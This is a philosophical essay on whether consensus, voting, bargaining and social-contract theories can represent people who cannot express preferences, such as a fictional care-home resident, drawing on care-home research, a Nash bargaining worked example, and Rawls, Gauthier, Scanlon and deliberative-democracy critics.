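# Whose values consensus and compromise represent, and the people who cannot state their preferences

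## The procedures and the people they may leave out

Consensus, compromise and voting let a group whose members want different things reach one decision. Political theorists study them mainly in parliaments, treaty conferences and committees, but families and care homes use them too. When some of the people affected by a decision cannot express their preferences in a form that others can understand, it is hard to maintain, as defenders of these procedures usually do, that the outcome represents everyone it affects. These people include infants and many people with profound cognitive disabilities or advanced dementia. The inability can last a few weeks, as it does after some strokes, or a lifetime.

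In a hypothetical care home for six adults with intellectual disabilities, residents and staff meet once a month to plan everyone's activities for the coming weeks, such as who swims on Thursdays and whether the minibus goes to the cinema or the park. They talk until nobody objects. Five of the residents speak or sign, but the sixth, Ruth, has never used language. She attends because the home wants every resident there, and the plan also determines how she spends her time.

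Ruth is fictional, but real homes hold such meetings. The Kansas Long-Term Care Ombudsman's *Resident Council* describes planning social activities as part of a nursing-home council's work. *On not being noticed*, by Finlay, Antaki and Walton, analyses a film of a monthly house meeting in Britain of five men with intellectual disabilities. In sixteen minutes the chair, a staff member they call Dave, went through the agenda, asked the men in turn about cycling, the cinema and a club, and wrote the decisions in a book. One of the men, Dom, has indistinct speech and relies on signs. When Dave summed up the cycling plan, Dom pushed both thumbs up across the table, but Dave was looking down at his notes. When the cinema came up, Dom shook his head and then waved both hands, palms down, above the table. Dave missed that as well. The researchers do not treat this as carelessness, since a chair has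 to get through the agenda and cannot watch everyone. All five men could use their voices to some degree, so Ruth is at a greater disadvantage than any of them.

### Four ways of deciding

In a vote, each participant expresses a preference and someone counts the preferences under a fixed rule, such as a simple majority. Krick (2017), in *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, treats hand signals and acclamation as forms of voting because they also make everyone's preference clear. A majority vote is supposed to represent the preferences of the people who take part, each with equal weight.

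A consensus procedure adopts a proposal without counting votes, provided no participant rejects it. The glossary of InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, describes how diplomats do this. The presiding officer judges the sense of the meeting, asks whether there is consensus, and declares the matter decided if no party formally objects. Krick notes that some chairs treat a frown or a mumble as an objection, while others recognise only a well-argued one. The decision is meant to represent the whole group, but actual support for it can range from full agreement to a bare majority, and in extreme cases one member dominates the rest.

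Theorists also use "consensus" in a more demanding sense, to mean that the parties have come to share a view. Spang (2023), in *Compromise in Political Theory*, uses this sense to distinguish consensus from compromise. People who reach consensus have changed their minds, whereas people who compromise each give something up and still think the other side is wrong. If half the home wants the cinema and half wants cycling, alternating weeks would be a compromise, and so would replacing both with a pub lunch that was nobody's first choice. *Valuing Compromise for the Common Good* describes a "classic compromise" in which all sides sacrifice something to improve on the status quo, and the will of the opposing side partly determines how much. A compromise therefore represents, in part, the claims that the parties have pressed, so someone must press a claim for it to have this influence.

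Deliberation is discussion in which people give one another reasons. It mostly prepares for a decision, which the group can then reach by vote, consensus or compromise. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the political theorists Gutmann and Thompson (2004) define deliberative democracy as a form of government in which free and equal citizens justify decisions with reasons that are mutually acceptable and generally accessible. The conclusions bind everyone for the present but stay open to challenge. In principle, the group considers everyone's claims on their merits, regardless of bargaining power.

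Gutmann and Thompson also write that a justification does not even begin if the people it addresses cannot understand its essential content. Taken literally, this means that nobody can justify the Thursday plan to Ruth, however good the reasons for it are. They do allow citizens to take part through representatives, so perhaps someone could hear the reasons and answer them on her behalf. Whether that would work depends on who that person is and how they know what Ruth would accept.

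### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Whichever of these methods the home uses, someone has to decide three things before the meeting begins: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those people value (measurement), and how to combine their values into one decision (aggregation). Baum (2020) describes these choices for AI design in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, but they arise wherever a procedure turns many people's values into one decision. Elections measure values with ballots, markets with purchases, and researchers with surveys, observation or even brain scans. People can revise these choices later, but only through a procedure that depends on earlier ones. For example, Baum points out that women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

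The staff in Ruth's home give all six residents standing, meaning that each of them counts. Under the aggregation rule, a plan passes if no one objects. The chair measures preferences by asking each resident in turn, and this step leaves Ruth out even though she has standing. The chair asks "Swimming, Ruth?", waits a few seconds and moves on. The minute book then has a blank or, more probably, a tick beside her name. No one at the meeting has learned anything about what she wants, yet the plan passes as if she had agreed to it.

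Children have no standing in elections, although a pollster could measure the views of many of them. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and Baum thinks leaving them out may not matter hugely as long as their parents have standing.

Research on care homes has paid little attention to residents like Ruth. In *Listened to but Rarely Heard*, Hutchinson, Gilhuly and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 studies of how residents take part in running long-term care homes. Only twelve described any approach to residents with dementia or cognitive impairment, although a Canadian industry figure cited in the review says that 76% of people entering such homes have some cognitive impairment. Three of the twelve described excluding these residents, and the other nine described trying to include them. The most common approach, found in five studies, was to open eligibility to everyone, which allows impaired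 residents to take part but does not make their preferences easier to determine. Three studies described bringing in representatives for impaired residents, three described memory aids such as flip charts, and one described informal private conversations. Nearly half of the reviewed articles were commentaries, so these counts are a poor guide to how often homes include such residents in practice.

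Preferences are difficult to measure even when people can talk. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A questionnaire about how she ought to drive would give a different answer from a record of her driving, and either could be taken as her true view. The person doing the measuring can also shape the answer. *Empowering words, disempowering actions*, by Jingree, Finlay and Antaki, examined recordings of residents' meetings at another group home and found that staff guided the discussion to produce certain kinds of statements and decisions.

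### Who goes unmeasured

The people whom a meeting fails to measure fall into four groups, and what others can find out about them differs a good deal.

Some people, including Ruth and all infants, have never had language. Their supporters can only go by their behaviour, which is ambiguous. For *Forms of resistance in people with severe and profound intellectual disabilities*, Nicholson, Finlay and Stagg filmed daily life in two British services. When a support worker approached Jake, a wheelchair user who has no verbal language, with a bottle of squash and a box of milkshake powder, he looked up, lowered his head and shut his eyes. The worker thought he was pretending to sleep and gave up after trying for more than another minute. Simon's behaviour was harder to interpret. He sat almost motionless through most of a fifteen-minute art session, his eyes apparently closed, while a worker moved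 his hand across a canvas. The researchers leave open whether he was resisting or enjoying the touch and attention.

Others had language and have lost it. A woman with advanced dementia may have told her daughter for thirty years that she hated coach trips, and the daughter can tell the meeting this. Ruth has left no such record. The loss is often gradual, and while it is happening other people may struggle to tell a refusal from an inability to answer. NIHR, the British public funder of health research, describes this difficulty in hospital patients with dementia. In the study by Nicholson and colleagues, Thomas still spoke on some days, often about a topic from several minutes before. An advocacy group of seven came into his bedroom to see whether he would take part in a questionnaire, and left saying that he was too tired. Minutes later the researcher passed his door and saw him open his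 eyes, notice her and quickly shut them again. When she said his name, he gave her a big smile. She felt confident that he had feigned tiredness to avoid the visitors.

A third kind of resident has views and expresses them, but in ways the people present cannot understand. Dom is one example, since many of his signs make sense only to someone who knows him. His housemate Victor is another. He can speak in full sentences but often speaks too quietly for anyone to hear.

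Finally, some people speak audibly but have little influence because of how they speak. Alec, at the same table, phrases most of what he says as a question, even when he is telling someone something. While Dave worked through the activities, Alec was asking the researcher where France was and whether there would be coaches. The group had just been discussing holidays, so his questions could have been a contribution to that discussion, but they remained a side conversation. Political theorists use the term "internal exclusion" for being present in a discussion without being taken seriously, and it also happens to many people without disabilities.

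A remedy that suits one of these people can be useless or harmful to another. Alec needs a chairperson who accepts more ways of speaking as contributions. Victor needs a microphone, and Dom needs someone at the table who knows his signs and is looking at him. Appointing someone to decide for Dom would take away a say that he is able to exercise. For the woman with dementia, it helps to find out what she used to say and then ask how far that should govern her life now. None of this helps Ruth. She will not answer "Swimming, Ruth?" however long people wait, so her supporters have to watch her over weeks, compare notes and infer what she prefers.

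Which group a person falls into also depends on who is listening. A new member of staff might think Dom has nothing to say, and an observer who knew Ruth well might find that she has a way to express preferences after all. The Challenging Behaviour Foundation (2025), a British charity, insists that it is possible to find out what matters to people with severe or profound learning disabilities. The film evidence supports this for likes and dislikes that people show on the spot, though Simon's are still hard to interpret. It gives much less support for wishes about next month's timetable, and it is uncertain whether Ruth has any such wishes. The difficulty remains even in person-centred care. Nieuwenhuis, Nijs and Maes (2025) observe in *Person-Centred Care for People with Profound Intellectual and Multiple Disabilities* that many of its components assume people can put their wishes, needs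 and values into words.

People not yet born are like Ruth in that nobody can ask them anything and they have left no earlier statements. Baum adds that nobody can observe or scan them either, so the only source left is a proxy, someone who states a view in another person's place. Ruth's supporters can also watch her stiffen or relax, and if they guess wrong about swimming, her face may show it by Thursday afternoon. Anyone who guesses wrong about the people of 2200 will not live to see such a correction. Future people could also vastly outnumber the living, so the choice of proxy for them could change the whole result, whereas a mistake about Ruth mostly affects her alone.

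### Preference, judgement and interest

"What Ruth wants" can mean her preferences, her judgements or her interests. Suppose she laughs in the water but pulls away whenever someone brings out her swimming costume, and her physiotherapist thinks swimming keeps her hips mobile. Her preferences are what she likes or wants, and she apparently likes the water but not the changing room. A judgement is what a person decides after weighing wants and reasons, for instance that swimming is worth ten cold minutes in the changing room. Nobody knows whether Ruth makes such judgements. Her interests are what is good for her, which on the physiotherapist's view includes swimming, whether or not she likes it.

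*Saying no to the staff* (Finlay, Antaki and Walton, 2008) describes an open conflict between preference and interest in another home. Matthew, a man of 36 with a vocabulary of perhaps twenty words, did not want to step on the scales at the monthly weigh-in. He made his sound for "no" and turned away. A staff member told him that he did not have to, then carried the scales over and set them at his feet. By the sixth invitation he was edging his feet away from them. Weighing helps staff spot illness, so they could argue that it was in his interest. But that argument is easy to make when it also suits the person making it, and the staff had to answer for any gap in the records. The film cannot show which consideration moved them.

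There is disagreement about whether Matthew's refusal is a preference or a decision. One could call it a mere preference, which his interest in good health may override. Nicholson and colleagues argue that supporters should understand such resistance as decision-making, and they question the standard psychiatric manual's description of people with severe intellectual disabilities as unable to make responsible decisions about their own or others' well-being. The label matters in practice because most people think it is more serious to overrule someone's decision than to go against their preference.

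### Two meanings of "represented"

The claim that a procedure represents everyone conflates two ideas. One is that the people deciding take each person's interests into account. The other is that each person has a say, so what they express can change the outcome. Baum traces much of the appeal of collective decision procedures to the second idea, the intuition behind "no taxation without representation".

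Political theory has tended to want representatives both to serve people's interests and to respond to their wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* treats Hanna Pitkin's account as one of the most influential. Pitkin distinguished formalistic, descriptive, symbolic and substantive views of representation. An article in the journal *Raisons politiques*, also titled *Political Representation*, defines the substantive kind as acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to their wishes. For most adults, these two requirements roughly agree, and when they don't, the person can complain. But kind and observant staff could give Ruth's interests full weight and plan excellent Thursdays for her without anything she did affecting the plan. Dom had a seat at the table and a turn in the round, so he formally had a say, but some of what he expressed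 still had no effect.

Political representation has a respectable tradition of trustees, who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, follow their own understanding of the best action. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that their member of Parliament should serve the whole nation's interest. Those voters could decline to re-elect him, but Ruth cannot dismiss whoever plans her Thursdays. She can pull away when someone takes out the swimming costume, but whether that gives her a say depends on how the staff respond.

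## What consensus, bargaining and voting each do with a silent person

Suppose Ruth loves the water, and her home has to choose between the pool and the park for Thursday afternoons. Two of the other residents want the pool and three want the park, so the park wins a show of hands by three to two. If anyone had known what Ruth wanted and counted it, the vote would have been a tie.

### Votes and objections

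In a vote, a person who expresses nothing has no weight, because the totals are the same whatever she wants. This is true even when her silence affects the result. Some bodies require a majority of all members, not just of the votes cast. Under that rule, three votes for the park out of six members would be too few, so Ruth's silence would have the same effect as a vote against it. That happens to suit her, but if three of the others had wanted the pool, her silence would have blocked the pool too.

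The other residents may vote with Ruth in mind. If one of the park's supporters has seen her laughing in the water and changes sides, the pool wins. But he has only one vote and can't use it for both Ruth and himself. Unless someone casts an extra vote in Ruth's place, another resident can represent her only by giving up his own say.

A consensus procedure protects people through their power to object, which no majority can override. A resident who can say no can stop any plan that would leave him worse off than he is now, so every plan that passes is one that such residents can at least live with. Ruth lacks this protection, because she counts as consenting if the chair hears no objection from her. The group can then pass, without dissent, a plan that gives the other five a slightly better afternoon and takes away the one hour of the week she enjoys. The others also don't have to offer her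 anything in return, as they would for a resident who was holding up the plan.

When the others disagree among themselves, the existing arrangement continues, which can help or harm Ruth. She keeps her Thursday swim if the residents already go and one of them refuses to give it up. But if they have never gone to the pool, one resident who dislikes chlorine can keep her from swimming for years.

Reading Ruth's silence as an objection would be no better, because nothing could ever pass and she would be stuck with every current arrangement, including those she hates. A chair who accepts a frown as an objection might instead count Ruth's pulling away from the swimming costume as one. That would give her something like a veto, but it would be hard to tell what she was vetoing, since she may mind only the cold changing room. She also pulls away on Thursday, when the costume appears, weeks after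 the meeting.

### Dividing twelve units

People who bargain can walk away, and what each of them would have after walking away affects what they get if they stay. Economists describe a bargaining problem by listing the payoffs that the parties could reach together and the payoffs they would have if they failed to agree, which is the disagreement point. A bargaining rule, in the definition that Kibris (2008) gives, selects one of the reachable outcomes for each such problem. The best-known rule comes from the mathematician John Nash, who proposed it in 1950. It selects the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points. If person 1 receives u₁ and would have had d₁ without an agreement, and so on for n people, the rule maximises

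(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

Nash derived the rule for two people from four axioms, and Baqaee (2011), in *Sharing a Risky Cake*, credits John Harsanyi with extending the result to any number of people. One axiom is symmetry, which means that if everyone has the same reachable payoffs and the same disagreement point, everyone receives the same payoff. Another is that removing options nobody would have chosen does not change the outcome. The other two are that no possible gain is wasted and that the outcome does not depend on the scale used to measure each person's utility.

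Take three people, Ana, Ben and Cal, who have 12 units of something to divide. Each person's utility equals the units he or she receives. Cal cannot communicate. If all three are parties and none of them would get anything without an agreement, the rule maximises a × b × c, where the three shares add up to 12. The answer is 4 each, with a product of 64. (Shares of 5, 4 and 3 give only 60.)

Now suppose Ana could secure 3 units on her own. The rule then maximises (a − 3) × b × c, which gives Ana those 3 units and splits the remaining 9 equally among all three people. Ana gets 6, and Ben and Cal get 3 each, one unit less than they would each get if Ana had no alternative.

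A person who cannot communicate is more likely to be in the opposite position. If Cal relies on the other two for food and care, a breakdown might leave him worse off than having nothing, say at −3. There are then 15 units of gain to share, 5 for each person. Cal's 5 start from −3, so he ends up with 2 while Ana and Ben get 5 each, even though he needs the agreement most. A greater need doesn't raise his share either. Suppose the disagreement points are back at zero and every unit does Cal ten times as much good as it does Ana. All the products are then ten times larger, and the largest is still at 4 units each.

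The example so far has counted Cal as a party, but the formula doesn't determine who the parties are. If Ana and Ben leave him out, they maximise a × b and take 6 each. If Cal is included, any division that gives him nothing has a product of zero, the lowest possible. Whether he is likely to be included depends on what the rule is for. An arbitrator who uses it to recommend a fair division can include Cal and estimate his payoffs. The three-person version is doubtful as a prediction of what self-interested people will do, because it assumes that nobody can have anything until Cal agrees. Ana and Ben can divide the 12 units without him, and each gets 2 more units by doing so.

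But Ben is fond of Cal. After the bargain, he splits his 6 units into b for himself and c for Cal so as to maximise ln b + ½ ln c. The logarithms mean that each extra unit matters less than the one before, and the ½ means that Ben gives Cal's share half the weight of his own. At the best split, a little more for either of them would be worth the same to Ben, so 1/b = 1/(2c), and b is twice c. Ben keeps 4 units and gives Cal 2.

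| Situation | Ana | Ben | Cal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three are parties, disagreement points of 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| All three are parties, Ana could secure 3 alone | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| All three are parties, a breakdown would leave Cal at −3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Cal is left out | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Cal is left out, Ben shares his 6 units | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Ben has 4 units in both the first row and the last, but in the last row Cal has 2 fewer and Ana has 2 more. Everything Cal receives comes out of Ben's share, yet Ana gains from leaving Cal to Ben's kindness instead of bargaining equally three ways, even if she never considered Cal. Even if Ben cared about Cal exactly as much as about himself, they would have only 3 units each. For Cal to get the 4 he would have had as an equal party, Ben would have to give Cal's share twice the weight of his own, which would leave Ben with 2.

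Two units are better than none, and even as a full party, Cal would get no more than two if desperate for an agreement. Relying on other people's concern can therefore be as good for the silent person as taking part in the bargaining. But it is less secure, because Ben may die, move away or lose interest, and it puts the whole burden on whoever happens to care.

### Contracts among contributors

Perhaps Cal is excluded only because he cannot make his demands known, and Ana and Ben would have to include him if he could. Social contract theory offers a way to test this, because it explains justice or morality by an agreement that nobody actually has to make. Eggers points out in *Applied ethics* that modern contractarians such as David Gauthier treat the agreement as purely hypothetical. He argues that they therefore don't have to exclude small children, comatose patients and people with severe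 mental disabilities simply because these people cannot expressly consent.

For Gauthier, a person's place in the agreement depends on whether others gain by cooperating with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes him as the most prominent modern exponent of the view, rooted in Hobbes, that morality consists of the forms of cooperation that benefit self-interested people. A weaver who could neither speak nor write would have a place in such an agreement if the others wanted his cloth. Ruth needs more than she can produce, so learning to speak would not get her a place unless she also had something to offer.

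Gauthier saw this consequence in *Morals by Agreement*, in a passage that Nussbaum (2003) uses to open her discussion of disability in *Beyond the Social Contract*. He says that old people have paid for their care by earlier work and that the "primary problem is care for the handicapped". When the services they require exceed anything they could produce, he thinks it a euphemism to speak of enabling them to live productive lives. On this reasoning, a woman with advanced dementia keeps a claim through the work she did before she fell ill, at least until expensive treatment prolongs her life, which Gauthier also finds worrying. Ruth has no earlier work on which to base such a claim.

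People who love Ruth can still look after her, as Ben looks after Cal, but her care then depends on their affection and comes out of their share. Gauthier's defenders can say that he set out to show how much of morality even selfish people have reason to accept, and that it would be surprising if they had reason to accept all of it. That describes his project fairly, but it also means that his agreement cannot be the whole of justice unless Ruth has no claim to justice, which few people would accept.

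### Rawls's postponement

John Rawls designed his agreement so that bargaining power would not decide the outcome. In his thought experiment, the original position, people choose the basic principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their own sex, race, talents, values or social position. Rawls argues that such people would allow inequalities of income and wealth only where these benefit the worst off, a rule he calls the difference principle. Ana could not use her ability to secure 3 units alone as a bargaining advantage, because she would not know that she was Ana.

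The people choosing behind Rawls's veil know that everyone they choose for can work and take part in society. Rawls assumes citizens who are "normal and fully cooperating members of society over a complete life". He puts aside "for the time being" both temporary disabilities and permanent ones severe enough to prevent cooperation, to get a clear view of what he considers the fundamental question. In *Political Liberalism* he lists this among the problems on which his theory may fail, and writes that either political justice does not cover everything or his theory is wrong for this case. He thinks it obvious that there is a duty towards all human beings, however severe their disabilities, but Stark (2007) notes in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice* that Rawls does not say whether it is a duty of justice.

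Stark separates two kinds of people whose cases Rawls postponed. Rawls's "persons" have two moral powers, the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. A man with a severe brain or spinal injury may have both powers but be almost unable to move or communicate. Rawls's principles need a justification that is acceptable to all persons, so leaving this man out conflicts with Rawls's own premises. Ruth may lack both powers. Her exclusion is more fundamental, because the theory exists to justify principles to people who can understand reasons. Gutmann and Thompson's account of deliberation had the same difficulty with the Thursday plan.

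The philosopher Brian Barry found Rawls's postponement bizarre. Rawls holds that nobody deserves his natural endowments and that such luck should not determine how people fare, and poor health is about as clear a case of undeserved bad luck as there is. Stark, who gives the best defence of Rawls on this point, argues that helping to produce something and having unusual needs are different kinds of reasons for receiving a share. If the veil hid both, the difference principle would distribute income without regard to who had worked or who needed more.

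Eva Kittay's book *Love's Labor* (1999) made the postponement a central issue. Nussbaum describes Kittay's daughter Sesha, then a young woman, who loved music and pretty dresses, swayed to songs and hugged her parents, and who would never walk, talk or read. Kittay objects that Rawls leaves care off his list of primary goods, the things he thinks anyone would want whatever their plans, and leaves the ability to give and receive care out of the moral powers. She also objects that his idea of social cooperation has no place for dependent people. She proposes a public ethic of care that she calls *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby.

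In the twelve-unit example, *doulia* would mean that Ana helps make up what Ben spends on Cal. That would remedy an injustice to Ben but do less for Cal. If Ana gave Ben 2 units, so that he had 8 to divide as before, Cal would receive about 2.7, still well short of 4. *Dependency in Justice* (2010) reaches a similar conclusion about Rawls's theory. His liberalism can absorb a modified version of some of Kittay's changes, and it then supports much of the work of caring. Her other changes are incompatible with the theory, and even if it adopted them, it would not include "utter dependents".

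Nussbaum mainly objects to the whole contract tradition, in which agreements are made between parties who are roughly equal in power and ability and who cooperate because each of them gains. Rawls adds moral constraints, but in her view he never gives up this starting point, so people with severe cognitive disabilities are considered only after others have designed society's basic institutions. She does not regard them as a small special case, because everyone begins life dependent, many people end it that way, and an injury or depression can make almost anyone dependent for a while. She cites a 1998 estimate that nearly one in four American households was caring for a relative or friend over fifty.

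This is a strong argument for providing for dementia, since even selfish contractors might insure themselves against it. The argument is weaker for Ruth, because adult contractors know they were not born with her disability, unless the veil hides that fact too. Nussbaum does not ultimately rely on self-interest. Her capabilities approach bases human dignity on people's nature as needy, social animals and does not require idealised rationality. Ruth therefore counts from the start, but this is because Nussbaum's account of the person includes her, and no agreement has shown that it should.

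Rawls's defenders have tried to include people like Ruth without giving up the contract. Stark would keep the assumption of full cooperation in the original position and drop it at the next stage of Rawls's theory, when imaginary delegates write a constitution. The delegates must consider that they might turn out to be unable to work, so they would guarantee a minimum of goods such as food, shelter, clothing and transport, set as high as the difference principle permits. Some delegates will unknowingly represent people who lack the moral powers, and will act as their trustees. Ruth would do much better under this scheme than under Gauthier's agreement, which gives her no claim. However, the minimum can rise only to the point where further taxes would make the worst-off contributors poorer, so Ruth's claim is limited by terms the contributors have already settled. Stark counts this as an advantage,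 because it prevents extreme need, however great, from impoverishing everyone else. Nussbaum could reasonably answer that the scheme, though generous, still treats people like Ruth as an afterthought.

Wong, in *Cognitive Disabilities and the Scope of Contractualist Justice*, thinks that Rawls's theory already includes almost everyone. Rawls wrote that the capacity for the moral powers is enough, whether or not a person has developed it, and that people who could have joined the agreement "were it not for fortuitous circumstances" are owed equal justice. Wong puts infants, adults with severe cognitive disabilities and people with Alzheimer's disease in this group, and adds a principle that society must help people develop their potential. She also distrusts these labels. Forty years before she wrote, doctors predicted that babies with Down syndrome would never walk or talk, and many of those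 whose families kept them at home proved the doctors wrong.

That history is a good reason not to give up on anyone early, but it doesn't settle the case of someone who has had every opportunity and will never acquire the moral powers by any method now known. Saying that Ruth has the potential for them seems to mean only that she is human, and that a human being might, with different luck, have had them. Her potential is also an odd reason for taking her to the pool. She likes the water now, and this would matter just as much if she had no potential for a sense of justice.

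### Justification to a trustee

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism can better accommodate a silent person, because it involves neither bargaining nor a veil. According to his *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for "informed, unforced, general agreement". To find out whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, one compares the burden it puts on her with the burdens that the alternatives would put on others. The comparison is made between individuals, so many small complaints do not add up to outweigh one serious complaint.

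If the home cancels swimming for the cinema, each of the other five gets a slightly better afternoon and Ruth loses the thing she most enjoys. She would lose a vote five to nothing, but she might well win on Scanlon's test, because none of the five has as strong a complaint against swimming as she has against losing it. Her complaint counts even if she doesn't voice it, because the test depends on what a person in her position would have reason to object to.

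She does have to be someone to whom the others owe a justification. Scanlon ties this to "judgment-sensitive attitudes", such as beliefs, intentions and hopes, for which it makes sense to ask a person's reasons. For creatures without them, he suggests a trustee who considers a proposed principle on the creature's behalf and may reject it. Elmore (2021) explains in *A Critique of Scanlon on the Scope of Morality* that Scanlon thinks his theory could treat animals this way but prefers not to extend it to them. Scanlon thinks there is clearly reason to extend it to human beings with severe disabilities, because they are born to humans.

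Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on well-being, consider the trustee unnecessary. On their view, hurting an animal is wrong because the animal suffers, and asking whether one could justify the pain to its representative adds nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the contractualist answer that wrongness in the central sense concerns what people are accountable to one another for, and that animals fall outside it because nobody can meaningfully justify anything to them. This answer is at least consistent when applied to animals. But a contractualist who applied it to Ruth would put her outside the central part of morality too, which the trustee was meant to prevent.

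Scanlon's account therefore relies heavily on being born to humans. Elmore agrees with another critic, Matthew Talbert, that if birth is enough regardless of what someone can do or ever will be able to do, Scanlon cannot convincingly deny that he favours his own species. Elmore would base duties on the capacity for relationships, including affection, expectation and disappointment. That would include Sesha Kittay because of something she visibly does, but it would be less reliable for a person who shows very little, such as Simon, who sat almost motionless through the art session.

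Carruthers, a contractualist, makes the most searching objection to trustees in *Contractualism and Animals*. He considers the proposal that some of the people behind Rawls's veil should speak for animals, as a lawyer might represent a pet dog in a dispute over its late owner's will. He asks why nobody should then speak for plants, mountains or ancient buildings. Anyone who replies that a dog can suffer and a mountain can't has already decided what makes a being matter, but morality was supposed to come out of the agreement. Carruthers concludes that the proposal is circular, because it makes morality the set of rules that rational agents would accept if they already believed that animals had moral standing. The same argument applies equally well to a trustee for Ruth.

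Carruthers does not want to exclude her, and in his lecture notes, *Contractualism on animals*, he offers two other arguments for giving every human being standing. The first is that most people care about their infants and aged relatives as deeply as about anything, so rules that left these relatives unprotected would be unstable because people could not live with them. Treating the relatives as property would not solve this, since nobody would accept compensation for harm to his mother as he might for damage to his car. The second is that people who learned to set aside their sympathy for babies and the old might become able to set it aside for anyone.

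These arguments avoid the circle, but they start from Ben's affection for Cal. They improve on the twelve-unit example in one respect, since Cal would get full standing and not just whatever Ben could spare. That standing, however, rests on doubtful predictions about other people's feelings. Carruthers himself raises the objection that some communities have sanctioned infanticide and the killing of the old without collapsing. He answers that traditional beliefs held them together and that many lived on the edge of survival. But Nussbaum notes that in an earlier era children like Sesha, if they survived at all, would have gone into institutions that offered minimal custodial care. The societies that ran those institutions were not starving, and as far as anyone can tell, the practice did not make them unstable.

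So a trustee brings in a prior moral view, at least about who gets one. A contractualist can reply that this is true of everybody. In Elmore's summary, Talbert observes that Scanlon's test depends on what ordinary adults could reasonably reject if they were thoughtful enough, not on what they actually reject, so the theory in effect treats each of them as his or her own trustee. Ana is in the imagined agreement because the theorist began with the conviction that she is everyone else's moral equal. Of the three theorists, only Gauthier tries to do without such a conviction, and his agreement excludes Ruth.

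A defender might add, rightly, that this does not make the trustee useless. Once Ruth has a trustee, the person-by-person comparison gives her a chance against five people who want the cinema, which neither a show of hands nor a round of objections would do. The agreement cannot give her standing, but it can affect how much her interests count once she has it.

Scanlon's trustee is also imaginary, so a philosopher can stipulate what Ruth has reason to object to. At the monthly meeting, a real person would have to infer this from how she behaves in the water and in the changing room, and their judgment could be biased if they wanted to go to the cinema instead.

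## Why public argument favours people who speak well

Even a trustee who knew exactly what Ruth wanted would have to persuade the rest of the meeting, and some people are much better at that than others. Philosophers who defend public discussion hope that a good reason will carry the same weight whoever gives it, as they think it should. Their critics reply that discussion rewards a way of speaking that educated and respected people have mastered, so decisions drift towards what those people want.

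### The ideal of Habermas and Cohen

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in a discussion. He took the rules for this discussion from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Everyone who can speak and act may take part. They may introduce or question any claim and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. Only the "forceless force" of the better argument should move the participants.

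Habermas thought that people who argue in earnest take these conditions for granted, and that this gives everyone a standard for criticising discussions that fall short. He did not think real discussions met the conditions, and he later accepted that any actual consensus is fallible and open to challenge. Ruth is affected by many decisions, so her agreement matters under his test, but his rules exclude her because she cannot speak.

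The American philosopher Joshua Cohen turned a similar ideal into a theory of democracy. Peter, in *Deliberative Democracy*, quotes his description of an association whose members justify its terms "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". By "equal", Cohen means that the existing distribution of power and resources should not affect anyone's chances to contribute, and should have no authority in the discussion itself. *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation* (2006) quotes him as saying that real institutions should mirror the ideal procedure as far as possible.

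People with little bargaining power have good reason to like the kind of discussion Cohen describes. When Ana, Ben and Cal bargained over their 12 units, Ana got half of the total because she could secure 3 alone. In Cohen's discussion, she would have to give the other two a reason they could accept, and "I can manage without you" would not count because it is only a threat. Cal would still need some way to answer her, however.

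### The case against it

In the 1990s three American theorists, Nancy Fraser, Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders, criticised this ideal from somewhat different directions. Their objections fit together into one argument:

1. Public argument has a preferred style, which is calm, general and impersonal.
2. People of higher social status tend to have more command of that style.
3. People without it speak less, and they get less uptake, meaning that others give less consideration to what they want.
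4. What a group decides depends on what its members say and consider.

Decisions lean towards the values of people who speak well, even when everyone can take part and nobody intends to exclude anyone, but only if those people want different things from people who don't speak well. If a shy resident and a confident one both want a pool, the confident one can ask for it on behalf of both.

### The preferred style

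Young distinguished external from internal exclusion. External exclusion keeps people out of a discussion altogether. *Public Reason that Speaks to People* (Chambers, 2007) quotes a passage whose examples are supposedly participatory processes that include few women or working-class people and rarely involve people with disabilities. Internal exclusion happens to people already in the discussion. The others have unstated expectations of how a proper contribution sounds, and they give less weight to anything that sounds different. This happened on a very small scale to Alec, whose questions about France and coaches stayed a side conversation at the house meeting.

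Suppose a town council holds a hearing on whether to end the warm-water session at its pool. A retired accountant works out the subsidy per swimmer and compares it with the library's. A mother describes how her son stopped sleeping the winter the pool closed for repairs. Both have given a reason, and hers may be the better one, but a chair who wants to stick to the facts will listen to her politely and record only the subsidy figures.

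Young gave three arguments against treating the accountant's way of speaking as the neutral one. Dispassionate speech is often itself a rhetorical device, because it can make a self-interested claim look impartial. Standards of neutral speech also tend to disqualify people from less powerful groups, who speak in a different idiom or cadence. Finally, rhetoric can improve a discussion, since speakers who want to move particular listeners have to consider what those listeners need and care about. Chambers thinks this last argument influenced deliberative theory most. She traces the distrust of rhetoric to the Enlightenment and cites Kant, who defined rhetoric as the art "of deceiving by means of beautiful illusion".

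Young proposed to supplement argument with greeting, rhetoric and storytelling. By greeting, she meant explicitly acknowledging the people one hopes to persuade. Chambers recalls wondering what this had to do with democracy, but she came to think that reasons have little effect on people who do not feel acknowledged. Stories show what life is like in a particular social position, how the rest of society looks from that position, and where the speaker's values come from. The mother at the hearing, for example, told the council something about the pool that was not in the subsidy figures.

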